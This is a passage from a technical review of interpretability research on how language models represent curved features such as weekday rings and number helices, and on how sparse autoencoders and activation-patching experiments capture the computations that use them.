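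### Two tests of irreducibility

A ring in a plot could be an artifact of the projection or of how a researcher interprets it, so Engels and colleagues also measured reducibility numerically. Real point clouds rarely meet either condition in their definition of a reducible feature exactly, so they used two indices to measure how close a cloud comes to meeting each condition.

The separability index measures how far a feature is from splitting into independent parts. For a two-dimensional cloud $f$ it is

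$$S(f) = \min_{R}\, I(a;b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two coordinates after a rotation $R$, and $I$ is their mutual information, the number of bits that one coordinate reveals about the other. The procedure tries 1,000 rotation angles, sorts the points into a 40-by-40 grid at each angle, and keeps the lowest value. A round Gaussian cloud scores zero, because its coordinates are independent at every angle. For seven equally spaced and equally frequent points on a circle, simple counting gives 1.95 bits even at the most favourable angle.

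The mixture index looks for parts that never occur together:

$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ P\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

In two dimensions, the index is the largest share of the points that fits into a thin band around some straight line. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the band extends on each side of the line by a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from it. If a cloud consisted of two one-dimensional features that never occur together, at least half of the points would lie on one line. In the ideal weekday ring, however, no band this thin holds more than two of the seven points, so the index is only 2/7, or about 29%.

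An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index. Engels and colleagues calculated both indices for all 1,000 GPT-2 groups, averaging over planes formed by successive principal components, and ranked the groups by $S \times (1 - M_\epsilon)$. Weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th. All three groups, which the researchers had already picked out by eye, ranked high, although another reasonable way of combining the indices moved months down to 105th.

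The ranking is more useful as a filter than as proof. Several groups that scored above the months have no obvious interpretation, including one for the word "such". The indices are also purely statistical, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge, so they cannot show whether the model uses the shape.

A good score in one plane can't rule out separate states for the seven weekdays. If the model gave each day its own direction, with all seven equally far apart, the paper's definition would count the code as a mixture, but some projection of the seven points onto a plane would still be a regular heptagon. The order of the days is better evidence against such a code, because equal distances would give no reason for the calendar's order to appear rather than any other.

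Engels and colleagues found few interpretable structures relative to the number of groups they inspected, and they are unsure why. They may have failed to recognise some, their clustering may be too weak, most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, or few such structures may exist.

### How many latents a known curve takes

Bhalla and colleagues started with continuous quantities that should form curves and examined how trained SAEs represent them. They wrote prompts such as "They are 43 years old" and recorded Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream activation at layer 19 on the last token. The test set covers nine concepts, including 99 ages, 199 years, 420 combinations of weekday and time, and about 900 colours.

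They trained SAEs of five designs on 500 million tokens of general text. Two were the standard L1 version and TopK. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. BatchTopK fixes the total number of active latents across a batch, so some inputs can use more than others. Matryoshka SAEs arrange their latents in nested groups. The dictionaries had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, which is 8 or 16 times the dimension of the activations, and all but the L1 version had a target of 64, 128 or 256 active latents. Of the 25 SAEs of these designs, 16 explained more than 85% of the variance in held-out activations, and the main analysis uses only those.

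The measurement closely follows the definition of compact capture. For each concept, the procedure picks the decoder direction that explains the most variance, removes that part, and repeats on what remains. It then reconstructs the curve using only the first $n$ latents, at the strengths the SAE gave them. If an SAE captured a weekday ring compactly, the variance explained would be close to its maximum after two or three latents.

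As Bhalla and colleagues added latents, the variance explained kept rising and levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the ambient dimension. They conclude that current SAEs spread curves across many partly redundant latents. This result covers several SAE designs and is the best direct evidence so far that ordinary SAEs fail in the second sense.

The published curve averages over concepts and SAEs, so it may hide individual cases of compact capture. The activations also vary for reasons unrelated to the manifold. The weekday prompts, for instance, mention different times of day, and latents for the time would add to the variance explained without representing the ring. The researchers also don't know exactly what each manifold contributed to the activation in Llama.

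Another comparison suggests that the problem lies in the encoder. Bhalla and colleagues took the top three latents for weekdays and for colours. Projecting the activations onto the subspace spanned by the three decoder directions recovered the continuous shape more faithfully than reconstructing them from the same latents at the strengths the encoder gave them. A few directions thus spanned most of the visible geometry, but the encoder did not use them as coordinates for the whole curve.

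### What the individual latents respond to

Neuroscientists describe a cell by its tuning curve, a plot of its response against the value of a stimulus. Bhalla and colleagues plotted tuning curves for the ten most important latents of each SAE on the year prompts. Most of these latents respond over a limited range of years, and their responses fall off gradually at the edges, where they overlap with those of other latents.

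In most of the SAEs, some latents track the last digit of the year and become active every ten years, while others carry information about the decade. Because a last-digit latent is active at many separate places along the line of years, it doesn't detect a single stretch of the line. It fits better with the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed for numbers, in which years ending in the same digit share a point on the circle of period 10. This division requires few latents, since ten for digits and ten for decades could cover a century.

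The digit latents may have a simpler explanation. Llama 3.1's tokenizer splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, so "1987" becomes "198" and "7". The recorded activations come from the last token, so a latent for years ending in 7 may partly be a latent for the token "7". Measuring again at a later token, where the model could have combined the two pieces, would help distinguish these possibilities.

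Bhalla and colleagues mapped the receptive fields of SAE latents for weekdays. They sampled points throughout the space of the first three principal components, ran each point through the SAE, and coloured it by its most active latent. The space breaks up into regions that belong to particular days, much as in the seven-day dictionary described earlier. TopK dictionaries tend to divide the space into angular sectors, while L1 dictionaries divide it with flat boundaries.

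Different SAEs divide the same ring differently, so a map of where each latent activates partly reflects the SAE's design. Many of the sampled points are also activations that the model may never produce. The maps are good evidence that the latents specialise, but poor evidence of where the model itself separates Tuesday from Wednesday.

### Grouping latents by joint activity

If the latents for one curve are scattered through a dictionary, researchers have to regroup them. Engels and colleagues did so by the similarity of the latents' decoder directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can fail because latents that capture a curve compactly may be nearly perpendicular to one another, and latents that cover adjacent but separate stretches of a curve need not have similar decoder directions.

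Their alternative uses the couplings of the Ising model introduced earlier, which are zero when two latents are independent given all the others. The procedure has four stages:

1. Record only whether each latent is on or off for each input.
2. Fit the couplings by predicting each latent's state from all the others, with a penalty that removes weak couplings.
3. Divide the latents into communities with strong couplings, ignoring the signs.
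4. Keep a community only if a few principal components account for most of its activity.

Ignoring the signs matters because the latents for Monday and Thursday belong to one ring but are never active together. A method that grouped only latents active at the same time would separate them.

To check the approach, Bhalla and colleagues tested five similarity measures on latents whose groups they already knew. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one latent is on given that another is) separated the groups most clearly. Decoder cosine similarity and the correlation between strengths did not recover the groups.

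The test covers only nine latents, the top three for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature). Nine of their 36 pairs share a concept. A dictionary has tens of thousands of latents, most of which belong to no known curve, so the test is weak evidence of how many false groups a measure would produce. It also gives no reason to prefer the Ising model to conditional co-activation, which is much simpler to compute.

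The choice of latents probably also made decoder similarity less effective. If the top three came from the paper's usual selection procedure, each was chosen to explain variance that the previous ones had not, which favours directions far apart. The clustering that Engels and colleagues used on Mistral links each latent to its nearest neighbours, so a chain of links can run all the way around a ring even if latents on opposite sides are dissimilar. Three latents picked from different parts of the ring leave out most of that chain. Decoder similarity may therefore work well when many latents lie in one plane and badly when only a few span it.

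Bhalla and colleagues then ran the full procedure on one BatchTopK dictionary with 32,768 latents and recovered communities for temperature, colours and political bias. They do not name the weekday ring, which decoder similarity had found in two other models, among the recoveries. They also found a community that nobody had been looking for, whose latents concern measurement error and imprecision in scientific text and appear to be arranged by degree of uncertainty. They present this as a demonstration that the method can generate hypotheses.

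They acknowledge that some latents respond to several unrelated things, which blurs the pattern of joint activity, and that the groups can be only as good as the underlying tiling. They call recovery after training "possible but unreliable". That seems fair, because their evidence shows that some curves can be reassembled from an ordinary SAE but doesn't include an estimate of what share of curves a search would find.

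### Do curves account for the reconstruction error?

Tiling affects how a dictionary organises a curve, but curved features might also account for some of what SAEs fail to reconstruct. Even very large SAEs leave a substantial error, and the question is how much of it comes from curves.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error in SAEs for Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they found the linear map that best predicts the SAE's error from the activation. They call the predicted part linear error and the remainder nonlinear error. A large linear error suggests that the SAE is mostly missing certain subspaces. In their main comparisons, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error.

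The two parts behave differently as dictionaries grow. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, Engels, Smith and Tegmark fitted the share of variance that an SAE with $W$ latents leaves unexplained:

$$0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

By this formula, an SAE with 16,000 latents leaves about 31% of the variance unexplained, one with a million leaves about 22%, and no size gets below 18.6%. The nonlinear error stays at about 12% of the variance as the SAE grows, so nearly all the improvement comes from reducing the linear error. In some other layers, the nonlinear error falls somewhat with size.

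Curves could be one source of a persistent nonlinear error. If a few directions approximate a ring, the leftover error changes direction several times on the way around, and a linear map cannot predict it. But this error should shrink quickly as the dictionary grows, because more latents can tile a low-dimensional curve more finely. Rings and helices are therefore unlikely to explain an error that stays constant while the dictionary grows about sixtyfold, unless the extra latents all go to other features. Features that fill many dimensions are a better candidate, since their error can fall extremely slowly with dictionary size. Dense noise would also be consistent with a constant error.

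To find out what the nonlinear error consists of, Engels, Smith and Tegmark trained new SAEs on it and, separately, on the linear error. The SAEs trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and their latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These modest differences suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer ordinary features that remain to be learned.

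They also replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower method that chooses latents step by step for each input. This cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. That error is therefore unlikely to come mainly from the gap between a trained encoder and an ideal one, although this gap makes even a simple circle hard to represent.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark also test how well a linear function of the activation predicts a vector's squared length. The prediction should be good if the vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular one-dimensional features. It is almost perfect for the activation itself, which they take as support for the linear representation hypothesis. It is clearly worse for the nonlinear error, so that error probably isn't a sparse sum of directions.

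The first of these results is not evidence against curves. A ring centred at the origin would fail the test, because its points all have the same length but no linear function can detect whether the ring is active. Any such function averages to zero around the circle. The rings in GPT-2, however, have an additional direction along which intensity varies. A linear function can recover the intensity and predict the length from it, just as it would for a single direction. The test therefore can't distinguish a cone from a one-dimensional feature.

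None of the main experiments measures the SAE's error on inputs with a known curve. A direct test would compare the parts of the error inside and outside the plane of the ring, for example on weekday tokens. Without such a test, the claim that curved features make up much of the error is a conjecture. The constant nonlinear error is weak evidence against the simplest version of that claim.

### Curvature and the known failures of SAEs

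Bhalla and colleagues also propose that curvature explains three common complaints about SAEs: dictionaries trained on the same data learn different latents, steering with a single latent often works badly, and automatically generated labels are often poor. Bhalla and colleagues have partly tested this explanation for the first complaint but have not tested it for the other two.

Many dictionaries can describe the same curve equally well, as the rotated directions for the circle showed, so the latents that SAEs learn could be unstable. To see whether this happens in practice, Bhalla and colleagues compared the latents of different SAEs using optimal transport, which finds the best overall match between two sets. The latents' decoder directions matched weakly. Their activity on random text matched slightly better, and their activity on inputs from a particular manifold matched strongly.

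The explanation predicts this result, but the result would probably occur even if the explanation were wrong. All the SAEs had to reconstruct the same activations, which varied mainly along one quantity, so any reasonable code would follow that quantity. A useful control would be an equally narrow set of inputs about something with no curve, such as breeds of dog. The comparison also mixes SAEs of different designs, whereas the original complaint concerns runs that differ only in their random starting point.

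Dictionaries may also fail to recover features for other reasons. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) distinguish the choice of representation from the number of latents allowed to be active, the coverage of the training data, and encoder errors. They cite a synthetic experiment with 128 known features in which TopK recovered 98.4% at $K = 20$ but only 23.4% at $K = 50$. A badly chosen sparsity level can evidently sharply reduce recovery, so a study of curvature would have to hold it fixed.

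The proposed explanation for the weakness of single-latent steering is that a latent for one stretch of a curve points off the curve, so turning it up produces an activation unlike any the model normally has. Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama by moving activations between the average positions of neighbouring values, and the output probabilities changed smoothly. They did not report a matching experiment with single latents on the same curves, so it is unclear how much of the weakness comes from leaving the curve.

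SAE steering can also be weak when the target is a category. In one benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, the task is to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. Steering with the difference between average activations scored 84.5, and steering with the corresponding difference between SAE codes scored 42.3. Which language to answer in is a choice between separate options, so a curve is not the obvious culprit. (The two methods used different layers, so the gap is not purely a comparison between SAE codes and raw activations.)

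The explanation for poor labels is the least developed. Bhalla and colleagues argue that latents in one group make sense only together, and that an automatic labeller given only one of them will miss the meaning or invent one. But a latent that responds to Tuesday is easy to label correctly, even if the label omits its place in a ring. Curvature would therefore tend to produce accurate but overly narrow labels, at least for latents that cover a single clear stretch of a curve. Labels would be worse for latents that mix several stretches or several curves. Nobody has yet measured whether label quality is lower for latents that belong to known curves.

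The usual scores may not be enough to answer that question. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe work in which, in several of the settings tested, SAEs trained on randomised models received overall interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real models. They also discuss cases where a single description fits several unrelated latents. Both problems can arise whether or not the features are curved. To test Bhalla and colleagues' explanation, researchers would need to check labels against close alternatives, such as whether a supposed Tuesday latent stays inactive on Wednesday.

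## Interventions on number and calendar arithmetic

A network can have a curve in its activations without using it to compute anything. GPT-2's activations arrange weekdays and months in rings, but when Engels and colleagues gave it prompts like "Two days from Monday is", it got only 8 of 49 right, and 10 of 144 similar prompts about months. Always giving the same answer would have got 7 and 12 right. Engels and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found the numbers up to 100 arranged in a U shape in GPT-2, but this arrangement turned out to have no causal role.

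Intervening on activations can show whether a network uses a curve that fits them closely. The fit alone can't show this, because it only measures how the activations are arranged. Suppose researchers ask a model what day comes two days after Monday and, during the run, move the activation at "Monday" to Thursday's position on the ring of weekdays. If the model then answers "Saturday", its later layers must have used that position to compute the answer.

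The general technique is activation patching, in which researchers save all or part of an activation from a run on one prompt and insert it into a run on another. To test a curve, they insert only the point that the curve gives for the new value. If the curve leaves out something the model needs, this works less well than inserting the whole activation.

A successful patch shows that later layers read the day from the ring, but not whether they then rotate the point or look up the answer in a table.

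### Earlier evidence of periodic number features

The idea that language models represent numbers with waves predates the work on the helix. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.74% accuracy on held-out sums. They converted each layer's output into scores for the possible answers, then split those scores, ordered along the number line, into waves of different periods.

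Long waves raised the scores of all numbers close to the right answer. Short waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, raised the scores of numbers with the right remainder. When the model added 15 and 93, for example, one MLP layer raised the scores of even numbers. The five strongest waves in the final scores were enough to pick out 108. Removing the long waves from the attention outputs, or the short ones from the MLP outputs, did not hurt performance. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and that attention mainly supplies the remainders.

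The short waves came from pre-training on ordinary text. The same network trained on addition from scratch did not develop them and was less accurate. When training started with token embeddings from a pre-trained model, however, the network reached perfect test accuracy.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, argued that models represent each base-10 digit of a number on a circle. This fits the short waves, since a circle of period 10 encodes the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the causal evidence for this digit representation as limited, and they try to supply such evidence for a more complete curve.

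### Fitting and patching the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning them. The models correctly answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively, of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The periods for the helix came mostly from a Fourier analysis of GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360, which had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. They added a period of 100 because it was also strong and because people write numbers in base 10. The peak at 2 disappears if the analysis includes 361, so they treat the analysis as preliminary and rely on the interventions.

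To fit the helix at a given layer, they reduce the activations at the first number's token to 100 principal components. They then use linear regression to find the matrix that best predicts these components from the nine quantities in the helix formula, and map the result back into the full activation space.

For the patching test, they take two sums that differ only in the first number, such as 37 + 25 and 61 + 25. They run the model on the second sum, replace the activation at "61" with the helix's point for 37, and measure how much the logit of "62" rises. (A logit is the score that the model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores to probabilities.) They average over 100 pairs and compare the helix with four alternatives:

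- the real activation for 37, which gives a benchmark for a perfect fit;
- the first nine principal components of that activation;
- the four circles without the steadily growing term;
- a polynomial with nine terms, from $a$ to $a^9$.

They repeated the test on five other tasks in GPT-J. The table gives the rise in the logit at the layer where each patch worked best.

| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Circles only | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
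|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| $a$ modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers about 86% of the effect of the whole activation, compared with 73% for the principal components and 37% for the polynomial. The polynomial is the fairer comparison because it has as many terms as the helix and uses the same number labels, while principal components are chosen to preserve variance without using the labels. The polynomial does badly because a degree-nine curve can't rise and fall often enough to track the last digit. The circles alone do nearly as well as the full helix, so most of the useful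 information is periodic.

The helix explains the other tasks less well. It performs worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the equation, and on division it does no better than the polynomial. The helix is a good description of what GPT-J uses to add and subtract, but Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that number representations may contain additional structure that the helix misses.

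Overfitting is a risk because each layer has only 100 different activations to fit. A language model processes text from left to right, so the activation at the first number can't depend on the second. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%, and the helix still outperformed the principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect. They also fitted a circle of period 100 without any number ending in 3, and the missing numbers fell roughly in the right places, with 93 between 89 and 95. Removing the helix's dimensions from GPT-J's activations hurt addition about as much as removing the whole activation, which suggests that the model needs the helix and doesn't just respond to it.

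### Adding by turning a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with the "Clock" algorithm, which earlier researchers had found in small transformers trained on modular addition. On the circle of period 10, each unit is a turn of 36°, so 3 lies at 108° and 4 at 144°. Adding the angles gives 252°, the angle for 7.

For 7 + 8, the angles on the circle of period 10 are 252° and 288°. They add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. This is the correct last digit, but it leaves out the 10. On the circle of period 100, each unit is 3.6°, so the angles are 25.2° and 28.8°, and they add up to 54°, the position of 15. The circles with shorter periods make the answer more precise, because 14, 15 and 16 are close together on the period-100 circle and far apart on the shorter ones.

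Adding angles is harder for a network than adding vectors. If an attention layer simply adds the points for 3 and 4, the result lies at 126°, halfway between them. To reach 252°, the model needs something equivalent to the identity

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

For 3 + 4, with the numbers represented as angles of 108° and 144°, the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b gives 0.25 − 0.56 = −0.31, the cosine of 252°. A purely linear step can't compute this because it requires products of the two inputs.

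In GPT-J, the account has four stages:

1. The model represents $a$ and $b$ as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for $a + b$.
4. MLPs 19 to 27 and a few heads read the answer from that helix.

The evidence for the second stage is that 20 of the 448 attention heads account for about 84% of the heads' total effect. Eleven of these mainly carry the helices for $a$ and $b$, five write the $a + b$ helix to the output, and the other four do some of both.

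Patching in a nine-term helix for $a + b$ at the last token works better at some layers than patching in 27 principal components. The outputs of the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 increasingly resemble this helix, and most of their effect on the answer passes through later layers. From layer 19, the MLPs affect the answer more directly.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that GPT-J still solved 80% of the sums when about 1% of its MLP neurons worked normally and the rest were fixed at their averages. The inputs to the working neurons are periodic in $a$, $b$ and $a + b$, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing these inputs with fitted waves preserved roughly 75% of that performance.

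The third stage is the least certain. Kantamneni and Tegmark show the middle MLPs' inputs and outputs, but could not isolate how the MLPs turn one into the other. They suspect the MLPs use trigonometric identities like the one above. But other methods are possible, even in small networks. Some one-layer transformers trained on modular addition use a method called "Pizza", in which the MLP starts from the half-way angle and doubles it.

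The account also fits Llama-3.1-8B less well. Its number tokens have the helix, but the helix for $a + b$ explains less of what happens at the last token than it does in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama may use a modified algorithm because its MLPs are of a different type.

GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with the account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% are exactly 10 too low and 27.9% are exactly 10 too high. Numbers 10 apart, such as 37 and 47, are easy to confuse because only the period-100 circle and the steady term separate them. Answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, as would be expected if the model were failing to carry.

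Kantamneni and Tegmark tested a seemingly simpler way to add by fitting a straight line to GPT-J's representations of numbers and adding positions along it. The line explained 99.7% of the variation, but for answers below 100, adding along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. Small errors in position can change the answer when a single line has to separate 100 numbers, and the short circles may help correct such errors.

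### Moving weekdays and months around their rings

Engels and colleagues tested calendar questions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which are much better at them than GPT-2. Mistral correctly answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions, and Llama correctly answered 29 and 143. But neither model exceeded trivial accuracy on the same problems written as modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

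The intervention changes the activation at the starting day, "Monday" in the example. Engels and colleagues reduced the activations to five principal components and used regression to find the plane in which the days came closest to an ideal circle. They then replaced the old day's point with the new day's ideal point and set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts. The averaging removes any other copy of the day outside the plane, which might interfere with the patch.

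In early layers, moving the point on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, and usually more than replacing all five principal components. The circle therefore contains nearly all the information about the starting day that later layers use. The effect fades around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token. Engels and colleagues also tested points well inside and outside the circle in Mistral and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle.

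Engels and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) directly by intervening on the plane they had found by grouping SAE latents at layer 8 of Mistral, rather than on a newly fitted plane. They measured the original answer's logit minus the new answer's, so a negative number means the new answer now has the higher logit. The average was −2.01 with the SAE plane and −2.58 with the fitted one. When they used the same two planes at layer 6, the SAE plane still gave −2.32, but the fitted plane gave 0.03, so it had essentially stopped working.

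The dictionary thus located a plane that the model uses, and did so more robustly than a method that used the labels. This is causal evidence in favour of ordinary SAEs, but it applies to a group of latents rather than any single one, and it covers only the input to the calculation.

Engels and colleagues traced the calculation to the MLPs at the last token, and found a ring for the answer there at layer 25 of Mistral. The ring became visible only after they subtracted everything they could predict from the starting day and the number of days separately. Rings for both the input and the answer suggest that the model rotates one into the other, but none of these experiments tests whether it does.

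### Calendar questions as ordinary addition

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B adds months. They found that when asked what month is six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating a circular representation of the months.

The model's errors already point away from a rotation. When the sum stays within 12, as in three months after June, the model answers every month question correctly. When it has to wrap around to a new year, accuracy falls to 55%. A rotation would treat both cases alike, because a ring has no first month. (The questions that wrap around also tend to involve larger numbers, so this evidence is only suggestive.)

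To find where the model combines its two inputs, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which subspace of an activation carries a given piece of information. Let $h_o$ be the activation for the original prompt, $h_c$ the one for a second prompt, and $R$ a matrix whose $k$ columns are perpendicular unit vectors. The intervention swaps only the part inside the subspace:

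$$h = h_o + R\left(R^{\top}h_c - R^{\top}h_o\right)$$

Training adjusts $R$, but not the model, until the swap has the predicted effect. For instance, if the part that carries the starting month in "six months after October" replaces the corresponding part in "two months after April", the model should answer "December". Feucht and colleagues ran separate searches for the starting point, the number to add and the answer in four tasks: months, weekdays, hours and plain addition.

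In all four tasks, the results suggest that the layer 18 MLP computes the answer at the last token. Swapping the starting point or the number to add just before this MLP had the predicted effect in 93% to 99% of test pairs for the calendar and clock tasks. The rates were 62% and 64% for plain addition, where the two inputs were harder to separate. Just after the MLP, these swaps worked much less often, and the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points. Swapping the answer at that point worked in 85% of pairs for months and 94% to 98% for the other tasks.

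Some caution is warranted with these figures because the search looks for whatever subspace makes the swap succeed. The test pairs were new, but most of them combined questions already used in training, since only about 70 weekday questions qualified for the search. Patching between different tasks is a harder test because no search was trained on such pairs.

Feucht and colleagues inserted the relevant part of the activation for "6 + 8 =" into month questions, where it should produce "February" regardless of the question. At layer 18, patches from addition produced the expected month about as often as the model is normally correct. Across the three calendar and clock tasks, these patches produced the expected answer at least 40% of the time in each.

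The reverse patch inserts the part for a month question into an addition prompt. The part for "six months after August", for example, should produce 14. The patch produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, and never produced a month. Questions with the same answer, March, but different sums, 3 and 15, led to different numbers. The patch also produced the right sum for some questions that the model gets wrong, such as 30 for "twenty months after October". In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month.

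Weekdays have no standard numbering. The patches work best if Monday counts as 5. In a separate steering experiment, the best results came from counting Saturday as 0, and Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this. The two numberings may be equivalent. The experiment steered weekdays only on circles of period 2, 5 and 10, where 10 and 0 coincide. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, and the days from Sunday to the following Friday are 11 to 16, which match the steering targets 1 to 6 on these circles.

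### Steering the sum with circles

That steering experiment tested whether the sums lie on circles like those in the helix. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain addition to read the sine and cosine of the sum at each period from 1 to 150. Periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 stood out. The same probes showed the same base-10 circles on calendar questions, although none of these periods matches a cycle of 7 days, 12 months or 24 hours.

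The circles of period 2, 5 and 10 are not enough for every question. The numbers 4 and 14 share the same position on each of these circles, but as months they are April and February. On the circle of period 20, they lie on opposite sides. For months, Feucht and colleagues therefore also steered the circles of period 20 and 50.

Steering the model to a sum $n'$ involved moving the activation to the angle $2\pi n'/T$ on the circle of each period $T$. On average, this changed the answers as predicted in all four tasks, but only when the radius of each circle was set to ten times its normal size. Results for single prompts were noisy. Steering worked well for "seven months after January" but largely failed for "three months after January".

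The factor of ten weakens the result considerably, because an activation so far from its usual values might affect the output in ways that normal activations do not. Feucht and colleagues also say that the circles alone may not fully override later computation. The patches between tasks are better evidence because they insert values that the model itself produced.

### Where the ring is, and where the sum is

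The ring of months does not disappear while the model adds. Feucht and colleagues could recover a ring at the input word across layers. At the last token, they found no reliable ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the sum had appeared at layer 18. (Their probe looked only within the top five principal components, and Engels and colleagues had needed to subtract other content before the answer's ring became visible in Mistral. So the missing ring is weaker evidence than the patches.)

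This is compatible with the earlier interventions. Engels and colleagues showed that models read the starting day from a ring, and Feucht and colleagues showed that Llama-3.1-8B then does the addition on different circles. The ring identifies the day, which the model converts into a number. A dictionary could therefore capture the weekday ring perfectly, in one compact group of latents, and still miss the computation. To find it, a researcher would need the latents for numbers at the last token, and studying only the weekday token would give no reason to look for them.

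The result may not hold for other models. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama-3.1-8B and only addition questions, not subtraction questions such as "four months before July". They also did not work out how the model converts 14 to February.

### Twenty-eight neurons

The addition at layer 18 is concentrated in surprisingly few neurons. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons whose output vectors lie largely within the subspace for the answer, using a threshold they chose by eye. They found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. The neurons that passed the same threshold for months, weekdays and hours were all among these 28, except one for hours.

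The table shows the model's accuracy in percent, for calendar and clock questions that add at most one full cycle.

| Task | Normal | All other neurons in this MLP off | The 28 neurons off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 4.2 |
| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 0.5 |

The 28 neurons account for most of this one MLP's contribution to the task. Other parts of the model also contribute, since the other layers ran in every condition and accuracy stayed well above chance without the 28. The threshold probably missed some neurons with long periods, since most of the errors that appeared with only these neurons on were in sums of large numbers.

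Each of the 28 neurons activates periodically as the sum increases. They fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Within a group, the neurons' output vectors point in different directions, and each neuron's activity determines how much its vector contributes. For "four hours after 18:00", the contributions within each group add up to a vector that points roughly at 22.

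Llama's MLP is well suited to combining two inputs because each neuron takes two readings of the activation, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies it by the other. In 17 of the 28 neurons in the hours task, one reading depends mainly on the starting time and the other on the number of hours to add. One neuron's first reading is high when the starting time is a multiple of five, and its second is high when the number to add is one more than a multiple of five.

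The trigonometric identity for adding angles requires products of this kind. Kantamneni and Tegmark had suggested that this type of MLP might lead Llama to use a method other than the Clock, but it may just give Llama a more direct way to carry out the Clock. That is still a conjecture, and in plain addition all 28 neurons mix the two inputs in both readings.

### Circles or a bag of heuristics

A neuron looks like a simple rule if it responds when the starting time is a multiple of five and the number to add is one more than a multiple of five. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that arithmetic in language models consists of many such rules. They call these rules a "bag of heuristics", as distinct from both a general algorithm and memorised answers.

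They mainly studied Llama 3 8B and report similar results for the 70B version, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They first used patching to find the attention heads and MLPs that matter for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. These components accounted for 96% of the model's performance, as measured by the logit of the correct answer. Linear probes at the last token could read the answer accurately only from layer 16 onwards. In the MLPs of those layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for correct answers, although the important neurons differed considerably between the four operations.

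Nikankin and colleagues then plotted how strongly each neuron responded to every pair of numbers. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond to remainders or to a range of values for one input. For 226 − 68, many neurons each slightly raise the logit of 158, and together they make it the top answer. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern. This share depends on the threshold for a match and on the list of patterns, which the researchers drew up by looking at neurons.

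Nikankin et al. accept that Fourier features matter but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Llama 3 neurons in that work have patterns unlike those they found in GPT-J. But both groups studied GPT-J, and Kantamneni and Tegmark describe its addition as a Clock while Nikankin et al. describe it as a bag of heuristics, so the choice of model can't fully explain the disagreement.

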